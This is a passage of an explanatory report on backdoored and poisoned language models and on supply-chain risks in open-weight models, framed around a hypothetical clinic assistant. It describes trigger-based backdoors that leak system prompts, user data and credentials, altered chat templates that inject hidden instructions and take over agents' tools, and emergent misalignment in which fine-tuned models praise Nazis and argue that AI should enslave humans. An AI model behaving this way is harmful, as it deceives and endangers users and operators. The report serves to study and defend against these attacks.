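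Fine-tuning the prompt-revealing model on an unrelated task, sorting news stories, weakened its backdoor but did not remove it. The model still revealed its prompt in about 40% of triggered tests. It sorted the stories almost as accurately as a model that had never had a backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so measuring its accuracy on the new task would not have exposed the backdoor. The researchers did not report the same test for the email backdoor.

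The number of turns in a conversation can also serve as a trigger. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, trained four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to behave normally for eight replies and then produce a fixed sentence from the ninth reply onward. On average, the models produced the sentence in 98.1% of the later turns and 0.04% of the earlier ones. On two other collections of conversations not used in training, the average success rate was 91.7%. A test that stops after a few exchanges would not reach the trigger.

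The backdoor responded to the number of turns and hardly at all to the length of the conversation. In one of the models, it worked at the ninth turn in about 97% of conversations that averaged 1,800 tokens, but almost never at the eighth turn of conversations twice as long. The models appear to count turns using the markers that the chat template puts around each message. When the researchers rewrote conversations in an unfamiliar format, the backdoor's success rate fell below 5%, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by almost half.

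Lu and colleagues altered the part of the training program that calculates the model's errors, so that it rewarded the wrong answers at the chosen turns. They did not poison any stored data, so an operator who hired a contractor to fine-tune a model could check every training example and still miss the change.

A fixed, irrelevant sentence would attract attention, so the researchers also trained a subtler version whose answers shrank to one sentence from the ninth reply onward. These answers stayed on the subject but scored 1.9 to 3.3 points lower on a ten-point scale. A patient given these answers might simply think the assistant wasn't very good.

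### A voice as the trigger

Suppose the clinic adds a telephone line, where a speech model transcribes what callers say for the chat model. In *You Are the Trigger*, published in October 2026, researchers at Imperial College London showed that one person's voice can trigger a backdoor in a speech model. The attacker must tamper with the speech model's training and have recordings of the target, but two minutes of real speech were enough when the researchers added synthetic speech in a cloned voice.

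The researchers used the voices of five well-known actors. For their main target, the backdoor replaced the transcript with a fixed sentence in 90.2% of new recordings on a version of Whisper, OpenAI's open transcription model, and in 97.0% on NVIDIA's Parakeet. For recordings of other people, the rates were 1.7% on Whisper and 0% on Parakeet. The other four voices were harder to target, with average success rates of 50% to 68% on Whisper.

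A more dangerous version added or removed the word "not". On the clinic's telephone line, it could change "I am allergic to penicillin" to "I am not allergic to penicillin". It worked in 35% of the recordings where such a change was possible. However, this backdoor made transcription worse for everyone, raising the share of wrong words on one standard test from 6.7% to 19.7%, an increase that a careful operator would probably notice.

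In a third version, the speech model added an instruction to transfer money to the end of the target's transcript. The researchers passed the transcripts to agents in a simulated bank, built on GPT-4o and three Claude models, none of which had a backdoor. Whisper inserted the instruction in 93% of the target's recordings, and the agents carried it out in 48% to 82% of the cases tested. Multiplying the two rates suggests that between 45% and 77% of recordings would have led to a transfer. The study's abstract gives somewhat different rates of 96.9% for insertion and up to 87.5% for the transfer. The clinic could therefore choose an uncompromised chat model and still be exposed through the speech model that transcribes its input.

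Further training on clean speech almost eliminated the backdoor from Whisper, leaving an attack success rate of at most 2.3%. This defense was less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which takes in audio directly. There, training on unrelated speech only lowered the average rate from about 46% to 32%. These tests covered two voices. Software that disguises the speaker's voice also helped, unless the attacker had prepared for it.

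### Users who trigger a backdoor without knowing it

The triggers based on length, number of turns and voice need no action from the attacker once the product is running, and neither does the ordinary-text trigger in Hu and colleagues' study of agents. With a secret phrase, the person who triggers the backdoor is usually the attacker or someone he has reached, for instance through a document. These other triggers change who is at risk, because users can set them off through normal use. The attacker gives up control over when the backdoor acts and, except with a voice trigger, over whom it affects.

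The affected user would also find it hard to prove what happened. To reproduce a bad answer, the clinic may need her entire conversation, the system prompt and any leaflets the assistant retrieved. If the trigger was in her voice, the clinic would also need the audio, which it may have deleted for good privacy reasons.

Some of these conditions would affect certain people more than others. Patients with complicated illnesses probably have longer conversations, as do people using a second language who need things explained again. A backdoor triggered by a pair of medical topics would mostly affect patients with reason to ask about both. An attacker could choose such a condition to harm a group, or harm one unintentionally.

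None of the studies above trained a backdoor to single out a group, so this is an inference from how the triggers work. The closest evidence comes from tests on voices that resemble the target's. For one of the five actors, the backdoor in a Whisper model falsely activated on 10.9% of recordings from the 16 most similar speakers, and 10 of those speakers activated it at least once. For another actor, there were almost no false activations. A shared accent did not explain the pattern well, since in one test of speakers with the target's accent, all 22 false activations came from two people.

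Researchers planted all these backdoors themselves, in open-weight models that mostly had 12 billion parameters or fewer. None of the studies tested a backdoor in a product with real users. The results show that models can learn such triggers, but not how often, if ever, anyone has used one against the public.

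## What a compromised model can do to users and operators

A compromised model can give a patient false advice, push readers towards an opinion, send private data to a stranger, or write software that intruders can break into. Researchers have produced most of these harms in laboratories. There is less evidence of them in products in public use, where the cause is usually disputed.

### False medical advice

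Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical claims in The Pile, a large public collection of text used as training data, to see what models would learn from them. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the researchers chose 20 topics from each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications) and found more than 14 million references to them, in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. GPT-3.5 wrote the false articles, which replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field. The resulting models gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

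The researchers then reduced the poison to 0.001% of the training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information. These figures can both be right, since the first is a change and the second a level, but they leave the clean model's error rate unclear. If both count the same errors and 4.8% means percentage points, the clean model gave two or three bad answers out of 100, and poisoning added about five. If they count the same errors but 4.8% means a relative increase, the clean model gave almost as many bad answers as the poisoned one, and poisoning added about one in 300.

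The attack was cheap. The researchers estimated that poisoning a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which a language model could write for less than $100. That matches the 0.001% share if each article has about 500 tokens:

0.00001 × 2,000,000,000,000 = 20,000,000 tokens = 40,000 × 500.

This estimate assumes that the attacker needs a fixed share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size, but this may not hold for a false claim about a common medicine. Unlike a trigger, such a claim competes with every correct page on the subject, so an attacker may need more false articles for a larger dataset.

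The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks in the study, so a clinic that chose its model by benchmark scores would not have noticed the poison. A patient is even less likely to notice, because she is asking about something she doesn't know. A doctor might catch a wrong answer but would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, since clean models make many. Artsi and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, summarized 100 emergency-department visits, and only 33% of the summaries were free of errors.

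Alber and colleagues also built a check that picks out the medical terms in the model's answer and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. It warns about any answer that claims a relationship missing from the database. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 81.3% of its warnings were correct. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the researchers work, the check runs on ordinary computers and works with any model.

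The second figure would probably be lower in a clinic, because it depends on how common harmful passages are. If half of the test passages were harmful, the check flagged about 21% of the harmless ones by mistake. If only one answer in 100 were harmful, as might be the case in actual use, about 96% of the warnings would be false alarms. Staff who see that many false alarms tend to stop reading the warnings.

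The study is good evidence that a small amount of false text can change a model's medical answers without lowering its test scores. It couldn't measure injuries to patients, because the models were built for the experiment and no patient used them.

### Steered opinion and the Pravda network

The best-known alleged poisoning of public chatbots involves the Pravda network, about 150 websites run from Moscow. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It copies them from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies. The American Sunlight Project, a US organisation that studies disinformation, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that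 the network may be trying to get chatbots to repeat its stories, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers. The Decoder, a German AI news site, reports that NewsGuard used 15 stories, which the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025.

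A chatbot can repeat such a story because it learned the false claim from the network's pages during training, or because it searched the web after the user asked and summarised what it found. Only the first is data poisoning. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots, but counting how often chatbots repeat its claims can't establish that, because live search would produce the same count.

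Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, conclude that chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked websites reflect data voids rather than manipulation. A data void is a subject on which the web has few reliable pages, so a search returns mostly unreliable ones. The researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. In an informal test by the UTS author, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers.

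The 5% and 33% results aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard picked stories that it knew the network had spread, which probably raised its rate, and it tested more chatbots, some of them less widely used. Alyukov and colleagues describe their study as small, and 13 prompts cannot cover much of what the network publishes. The two explanations also overlap, because a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose. Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, points out that a story spread through enough fringe outlets can reach a chatbot's answers even if nobody planned to corrupt the chatbot.

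A better test would put the same questions to a chatbot with its web search turned off. If it still repeated the story, the story would have to come from the weights. Comparing it with an older model, trained before the story appeared, would strengthen the case. Training is a possible route, as Graf and colleagues showed in experiments with poisoned web comments. But the evidence on the Pravda network shows only that chatbots have sometimes repeated its claims, not that the network has changed any model's weights.

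When a chatbot repeats a false claim from a web search, it usually links to the source, so a careful reader may spot a dubious site. If it learned the claim in training, there may be no link to check.

### Leaked data

A model connected to tools can harm a user while answering her question well. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as a specialist assistant. When a user's question contains certain ordinary words from her field, the model looks up what the system has stored about her, such as her name, location and contact details. It then sends these details to the attacker's server in what looks like a routine search, and answers her question helpfully.

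*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tested three open-weight models of 7, 12 and 20 billion weights on questions from people who stream video online, people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. In every configuration, the models looked up the stored information and then contacted the attacker's server in more than 94% of triggered queries. The backdoored models scored less than 1% lower than the originals on a standard test of conversation. All the personal data were invented, and the tests ran in a closed environment.

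More information can leak as a conversation continues, because the attacker's server can return text that leads the model to ask the user for more details. The study estimates that five turns would expose about 7.8 of the 10 details in a user's profile, an upper bound that assumes the user answers every question. If each turn had a 50% chance that the user stays engaged and the trigger remains active, the estimate would fall to about 2.6 details. With a 25% chance, it would fall to about 0.8.

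These estimates come from a calculation, not from recorded conversations, and the calculation is shaky. The study describes two ways of adding up the leaks. Using the success rates under the stricter of the two filters tested, one gives about 7.9 leaked details for a fully cooperative user and the other about 5.2. The single-turn result is much more reliable because the researchers observed it directly.

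The user is very unlikely to notice, because nothing in the answer looks wrong. The operator could notice by recording and examining the model's outgoing requests. The attack also needs a system that both stores personal information and lets the model contact outside servers freely. The study argues that this combination is common where people run open-weight models themselves, and that commercial services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed. The clinic's assistant would be at risk if it could read patients' records and search the open web, but much less so if it could search only the clinic's own leaflets.

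### Unsafe code

The behavior of DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, suggests how a trigger might look from the outside. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase describing the customer in the system prompt. Without such a phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

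The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which the report describes as an increase of almost 50%. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of phrases and sent each of 50 tasks five times per combination. That gives 250 answers per combination, so 27.2% is 68 answers. If the 19% baseline also came from 250 answers, a simple calculation puts the true difference between about 1 and 16 percentage points. The Tibet result also appears to be the largest of the 121, and the largest of many results usually overstates the real effect.

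A language model judged the code, and its judgments matched a human reviewer's on 91% of a sample of 85 answers, so its error rate was about as large as the effect. The errors would largely cancel out if they were equally common with and without the sensitive phrases, but CrowdStrike doesn't report error rates separately for the two cases. However, it reports statistically significant differences for several sensitive subjects, which is more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone.

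CrowdStrike also included several of the sensitive phrases in requests for a complete website. Each resulting site had severe flaws, and on one, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. A request for a football fan club's website produced much milder flaws.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the cause. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the company deliberately trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association spread to its code. A more mundane possibility is that the phrases distracted the model, or that its training data contained less good code written for such customers. The pattern resembles a backdoor, but there is no evidence that anyone planted one.

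CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises them at the end of the report, which is a reason to want the tests repeated independently. The report does describe its method and list its phrases, though it withholds some company names. DeepSeek has since released newer models, and the result may not apply to them.

If the effect is real, it hurts the software's users more than the programmer who asked for the code, and it mainly affects groups that may already be targets of surveillance. A programmer could find the flaws by reviewing the code or running a security scanner, but would be unlikely to connect them to the customer's name, because that would require requesting the same code many times for different customers and comparing the results.

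### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

CrowdStrike's suggestion draws on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. In reply to questions unrelated to programming, it also began to praise Nazi ideology, recommend crimes and argue that AI should enslave humans.

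To measure this, the researchers asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o rate the harm in each answer. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original model never did. After the same training, GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. Weaker models showed almost no effect.

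The researchers compared several kinds of training. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that an assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code appears malicious, and that the model learns this character and applies it elsewhere. In support of this, other researchers found that training on insecure code strengthened an internal feature associated with toxic characters, which then became active on unrelated questions.

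Medical data can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. If the clinic's fine-tuner used enough bad medical advice, the assistant might also misbehave in conversations unrelated to medicine.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old by the standards of October 2026. Other groups have found the effect in Qwen3-32B, in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, in a version of OpenAI's o3-mini without the usual safety training, and in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Larger versions of these chat models were generally misaligned more often, except in the Gemma family. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and it is an open question whether the current leading models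 would respond in the same way. Developers may also have changed their training in response to the first results, which appeared in February 2025.

An outsider who can poison only a small part of a fine-tuning dataset would find it hard to cause emergent misalignment. In one follow-up study that Betley and colleagues cite, at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared, and a small amount of further training on good examples notably reduced it. A backdoor, by contrast, can need only a few dozen poisoned examples among thousands. The main risk of emergent misalignment therefore comes from people who control most of a fine-tuning dataset, including honest ones who have not noticed how bad their data are.

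Users would probably notice a chatbot that praised Nazis, so this behavior is easier to detect than a leak or a wrong dose. But Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a trigger was present, and ordinary users would see nothing wrong with it. The researchers caution that their questions, such as one about ruling the world, may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

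### What the operator loses

The clinic can suffer losses even if no patient is injured. Its system prompt may contain confidential instructions, and the experiments with input length showed that a backdoor can reveal them. Leaked patient data would hurt the clinic as well as the patients, because it had promised to keep that data safe.

Trust may be harder to restore than the service. Once a clinic announces that its assistant gave some patients wrong advice, every patient who used it has reason to doubt what she was told. The clinic would have to work out which conversations went wrong. In the earlier example of the assistant that recommended a pharmacy, staff could find the bad answers by searching for the pharmacy's name. A similar search wouldn't find wrong doses, so someone with medical training would have to check the advice.

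Even a brief exposure of data can force an operator to withdraw a product. According to ScienceAlert, OpenAI briefly took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 after a bug exposed users' chat titles and some account data. Programmers could find and repair that ordinary bug, but a clinic with a compromised model would have to replace the model, test the new one and go back to answering patients by telephone in the meantime, in addition to paying any compensation it owed.

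An operator could also spend money on the wrong repair. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review written for health systems, warns that hospitals can mistake a flaw from training for an attack on the running system. They could also mistake an attack for a training flaw. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for assistants that retrieve documents or use tools, malicious instructions in those documents are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data.

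### Why harm spreads through shared models

Many of these losses would reach other organisations at the same time, because thousands of products can run on copies of one model. Suppose 500 clinics each use a different model, and each model has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. On average, five clinics are affected, and the chance that all 500 are is practically zero. If all 500 use the same model, the average is still five, but there is a 99% chance that no clinic is affected and a 1% chance that every clinic is. Hospitals and pharmacies can handle extra work from five clinics much more easily than from 500.

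Second opinions are also less reliable when products share a model. A patient who doubts the clinic's assistant may ask another with a different name on a different website. If both use the same compromised model and her question triggers the backdoor in both, the second may repeat the mistake, and she will take the agreement as confirmation.

Faults can also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found largely the same pattern of insecure code, often in a more extreme form. The smaller model began as a version of Llama, so an operator who knew only that would not have expected DeepSeek's faults.

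Checking the answers used for distillation may not be enough to stop this. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers gave GPT-4.1 the insecure-code training described above and had the resulting model write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. A developer therefore can't rule out inherited faults by reading the data, though this result doesn't mean that every trait will pass between any two models.

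Sharing a model has one advantage for defenders, since a clinic that discovers a fault can warn the other 499. Those clinics can act on the warning only if they know they run the same model, and a product's name and website often don't show which model it uses.

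## The risks of models fine-tuned by third parties

A clinic may not know which model it runs, because many suppliers can handle and rename a model before it reaches a product. The clinic's model came through three suppliers, and real supply chains can be longer. The medical firm might have started from a model that a stranger had already altered, or combined models from several strangers. Any of those strangers could have added a backdoor or unknowingly passed one on.

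### From the developer to the product

Many fine-tuners publish an adapter instead of a whole model. An adapter is a small file of numbers that a program adds to the original weights. If W is one table of weights in the original model, the altered table is

W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are two much narrower tables that the fine-tuner trained. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are ten numbers wide, they hold about 82,000 between them, or 0.5% as many. Adapters are therefore cheap to train and quick to download.

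When the adapter is a separate file, an operator can see that somebody changed the model and can remove the change. But many people add the adapter to the original weights and publish only the result, W′. Countless combinations of original and adapter could give the same W′, so an operator can't tell from the file alone which model its maker started from. An investigator who has the right original can subtract it to find which weights changed, but can't tell from the result what the change does.

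Merging makes a model's history harder to trace because it combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) cites research showing that backdoored adapters can spread through merges and re-uploads.

Compression then changes nearly every number in the file. Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, estimates that compression makes a model 50% to 75% smaller. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of its original file, but the fingerprint can't distinguish a legitimate compressed copy from a tampered one, because neither will match it. Every other legitimate step that changes the file creates the same problem, unless whoever performs it publishes a verifiable record of the input and output.

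Some people remove a model's refusals and publish the result as an "uncensored" model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes criminal services that use uncensored models, often made from legitimate ones, to write phishing emails and malicious software. Uncensored models also have honest uses. The clinic's fine-tuner might choose one because the original model refuses to discuss overdoses. But these models usually come from someone other than the original developer, and people who download them expect unusual behaviour, so an unknown uploader or a strange answer is unlikely to worry them.

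Some commercial products are also built on another company's model. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Programmers who use Composer 2 therefore depend on Moonshot's choice of training data as well as Cursor's. There is no evidence that either model is compromised. If Kimi K2.5 did contain a backdoor, any further training by Cursor might weaken it but would not necessarily remove it.

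The supplier of a base model can harm those who fine-tune it. Haryati and Zychlinski cite work showing that an attacker can prepare a base model so that it captures the data later used to fine-tune it. If the medical firm had trained on real patients' questions, the attacker might recover some of them from the fine-tuned model.

### Popularity in place of a record

The main record of a model's origin is usually its model card, a description that the uploader writes. Nothing ensures that the description is true. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* reported on a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release, copied its model card almost word for word, and included a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers.

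The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fake became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. That is nearly four downloads a second, and both HiddenLayer and The Hacker News report suspicions that the count was inflated. Researchers then found six more repositories with a similar program. Like many repositories from honest volunteers, they had names that presented them as compressed, merged or distilled versions of well-known models.

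Other measures of popularity are just as easy to fake. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a November 2026 campaign whose accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars, the equivalent of likes, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each repository received roughly 200 stars.

Even an uninflated download count is weak evidence that a model has many satisfied users. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so one company that fetches a model every night can add hundreds of downloads a year.

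### Three places to hide an attack

An attacker can compromise a model through its weights, its chat template or the code in its files. Each needs a different check and repair.

| Layer | When it acts | What file scanners see | What replacing it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the files | When a program loads the file, or when a person or an agent runs the code | Often the dangerous code, though scanners have missed some | Prevents new infections, but does not remove software already installed or recover stolen passwords |
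| Chat template | Before every reply, in some cases only when a trigger appears | Readable text, which scanners seldom check for hidden instructions | Removes the hidden instructions, but leaves the weights and any other code as they were |
| Weights | While the model writes its reply | Only numbers | Removes the backdoor if the new weights come from a clean source, but not if they are another copy of the same ones |

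Security firms have studied malicious code the longest, and scanners still miss some of it. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded them. The hub's scanner did not mark them as unsafe, apparently because of how their maker packed the files. They seem to have stayed online for more than eight months. The researchers who found the models thought they looked more like a test of a new method than a campaign against real users.

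The newer safetensors file format stores weights as pure data, which prevents this kind of attack through the weight file, but other files in the same repository can still contain programs. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog investigated on 24 November 2026. An AI agent working for an unidentified person published a fake Llama model whose accompanying code stole passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on its own machine and accidentally published its operator's keys.

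Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model, which contained no weights, and the hub gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. An operator could have avoided this attack by refusing to run code supplied with a model, and a clinic rarely needs such code.

Refusing such code does not protect an operator from the other two layers. Haryati and Zychlinski note that a model that is safe to load can still be malicious when it runs.

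### Template backdoors

The chat template became a serious concern more recently. Pillar Security described poisoned templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues, some of whom work at Pillar, published tests of such templates in February 2026. The attacker they describe only has to download a popular model, change its template and publish the result.

If m is the conversation and T(m) is the text that the original template makes from it, the altered template T′ gives

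T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger;

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise.

Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as before, so the alteration cannot affect its answer. An attacker who changes the weights cannot be sure that ordinary answers will stay the same, because the model uses many of the same weights to produce them.

With the trigger, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, the hidden instruction was to include a web address of the attacker's choice, and the models did so more than 80% of the time. In the same way, the clinic's assistant could give patients false information or send them to a fake pharmacy.

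The researchers also tested agents in 3,868 simulated tasks from two benchmarks. The altered templates took control of the agents' tools despite all of the benchmarks' defences against injected instructions. Such defences generally look for suspicious text in messages or documents, but the hidden instruction is in the template. Hugging Face's automated scans also did not flag the altered files.

Fogel and colleagues argue that the attack depends on a model's ability to follow instructions, so making models more obedient may also make them easier to exploit. They add that a developer could also use a template to build in safety rules that users can't override.

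A template backdoor needs only the ordinary functions that every template uses, so it works on a fully updated system. An older flaw, discovered in 2024, let a template run commands on the computer of anyone using a certain program. Confining templates so that they cannot run commands closes that flaw but does not stop a template backdoor.

The weakness of hiding an attack in a chat template is that anyone can read the template. About 90% of compressed models on Hugging Face use the GGUF format. In April 2026, the roughly 180,000 repositories with GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so a hub or an operator could compare a new template with known ones and examine any differences. The comparison should be automatic, because a person could easily overlook the researchers' addition, which took fewer than ten lines in templates that can run to hundreds. A difference does not prove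 tampering, since honest volunteers may change templates to fix errors.

### The malicious models of November 2026

By November 2026, attackers were using altered templates on Hugging Face. The security researcher Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site, of which 226,310 held GGUF files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). The scan, run on 26 November, found five malicious models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day.

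An account called Mir2k had published two of the five. A GGUF file begins with a table that lists where the weights start and end, and software that reads the file ignores anything after the end. Mir2k had put a malicious Windows program after the weights, where it did nothing by itself. On 26 November the account changed both chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a line of code. A user who copied and ran that line would extract and start the hidden program.

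The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined a hidden program with a template activated later.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid and contained no hidden program. When a user's message included a certain common phrase, the template added a false instruction to download and run a script. The instruction could work only if the model was part of an agent with permission to run commands. Researchers did not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026).

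ThreatRoundup lists 1,946 downloads for the two Mir2k models and 482 for the other three, and describes all five as "uncensored". The headline of Düzgün's report misleadingly counts these downloads as "2400+ Victims". According to the report itself, the number of people affected can't exceed the number of downloads and may be lower. Loading one of the files did not infect anyone, and only people who ran the code the model printed, or let an agent run commands, were in immediate danger.

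Sources give different dates for Mir2k's model uploads. Faisal gives 22 and 24 November, and ThreatRoundup also reports that the account created its repositories on 22 November. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, which reposts an article from the Japanese site Gigazine, gives 14 November for the first model and 16 November for the second. All three, like Düzgün, report that the attacker activated the templates on 26 November. The hidden programs had therefore been online for between two and twelve days by then.

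Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the hidden program without the instructions that would lead a user to start it. The total of 2,428 counts these people together with those who got the active version. Because of the delay, a clinic could have inspected the template on 25 November, found nothing wrong, and received the malicious one in an automatic update two days later. The clinic could have prevented this by staying on the version it had inspected.

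Downloads continued after the report came out. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, puts the total at 2,807 when Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November, up 379 from two days earlier. That day, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the timdedid models still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models. Its digital fingerprint matched the malicious file's, and its page showed 173 downloads. Removing a model from a hub also doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

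The clinic would probably have noticed the Mir2k attack at once, because it put a line of code at the top of every answer. The attack was better suited to targeting hobbyists who run models on their own computers and are used to pasting commands. An attacker who wanted to harm patients could use the same method to add a less noticeable instruction, for example to recommend a particular product.

### Why five in 226,310 is not an infection rate

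The scan found five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000. It looked only for suspicious templates and data hidden in the files, and did not run the models to see how they behaved. If 10,000 of those repositories had contained poisoned weights, the scan would still have found the same five. The result is therefore no evidence of how common poisoned weights are, and one in 45,000 is not an estimate of the chance that a downloaded model is compromised.

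The figure is also incomplete for the other two layers, because the scan covered only what was online on 26 November. Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories in the JFrog case two days earlier, and most of the activity in the campaign that TechRadar describes came a few days later. That campaign created at least 201 model repositories and thousands of other pages. Some of the repositories were empty and others were fakes, and the campaign led people to malicious software through web pages rather than working models.

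Scans that look for other problems give very different totals. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security company that works with Hugging Face, scanned more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them (about 1.3%), compared with five models in the malspark scan. But many of the issues may be risky file formats or harmless mistakes rather than attacks, so 1.3% isn't an infection rate either.

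Scanning a model's weights would require a different kind of test from checking its chat template or file structure. Most chat templates follow a few thousand known patterns, and a GGUF file's table shows where the weights should end, so a program can detect departures from either. No comparable standard exists for the billions of numbers in a fine-tuned model, which are supposed to differ from the original.

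### Cheap backdoors in the weights

The security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear put a backdoor into an open-weight model for less than $100, using ten training examples. The backdoor could let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, which dates The Register's report of her work to 16 July 2026.

Ten examples is far fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed in GPT-3.5-turbo, but the two attackers had different control over the training data. A malicious fine-tuner controls the whole dataset and can show the model the same few examples repeatedly, whereas an outsider's examples have to work among thousands of clean ones. The two attacks also involved different behaviours and models. Her result is good evidence that such an attack is cheap, but the price and the number of examples are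 weak evidence of how reliably the backdoor works.

Haryati and Zychlinski describe a demonstration by the company ProjectDiscovery, which spent less than $50 training a model with seven billion weights. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model made a coding agent download a program that sent private files to the attacker. ProjectDiscovery reported that this happened in every test with the trigger phrase and in none without it.

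In another experiment, a model had a backdoor that activated when the system date reached a particular year. The model then leaked passwords or keys in at least 99.6% of triggered requests while still doing its normal work. An operator who tested it before that year would have missed the leak, but the experimenters also showed that monitoring the model's tool use could catch it.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports the same kind of attack on five open-weight models of different designs, using a separate adapter for each. The models worked normally on every other task the researcher tried. When he asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, all of their answers contained the harmful code. The trigger was the type of task, so programmers would activate it in their normal work.

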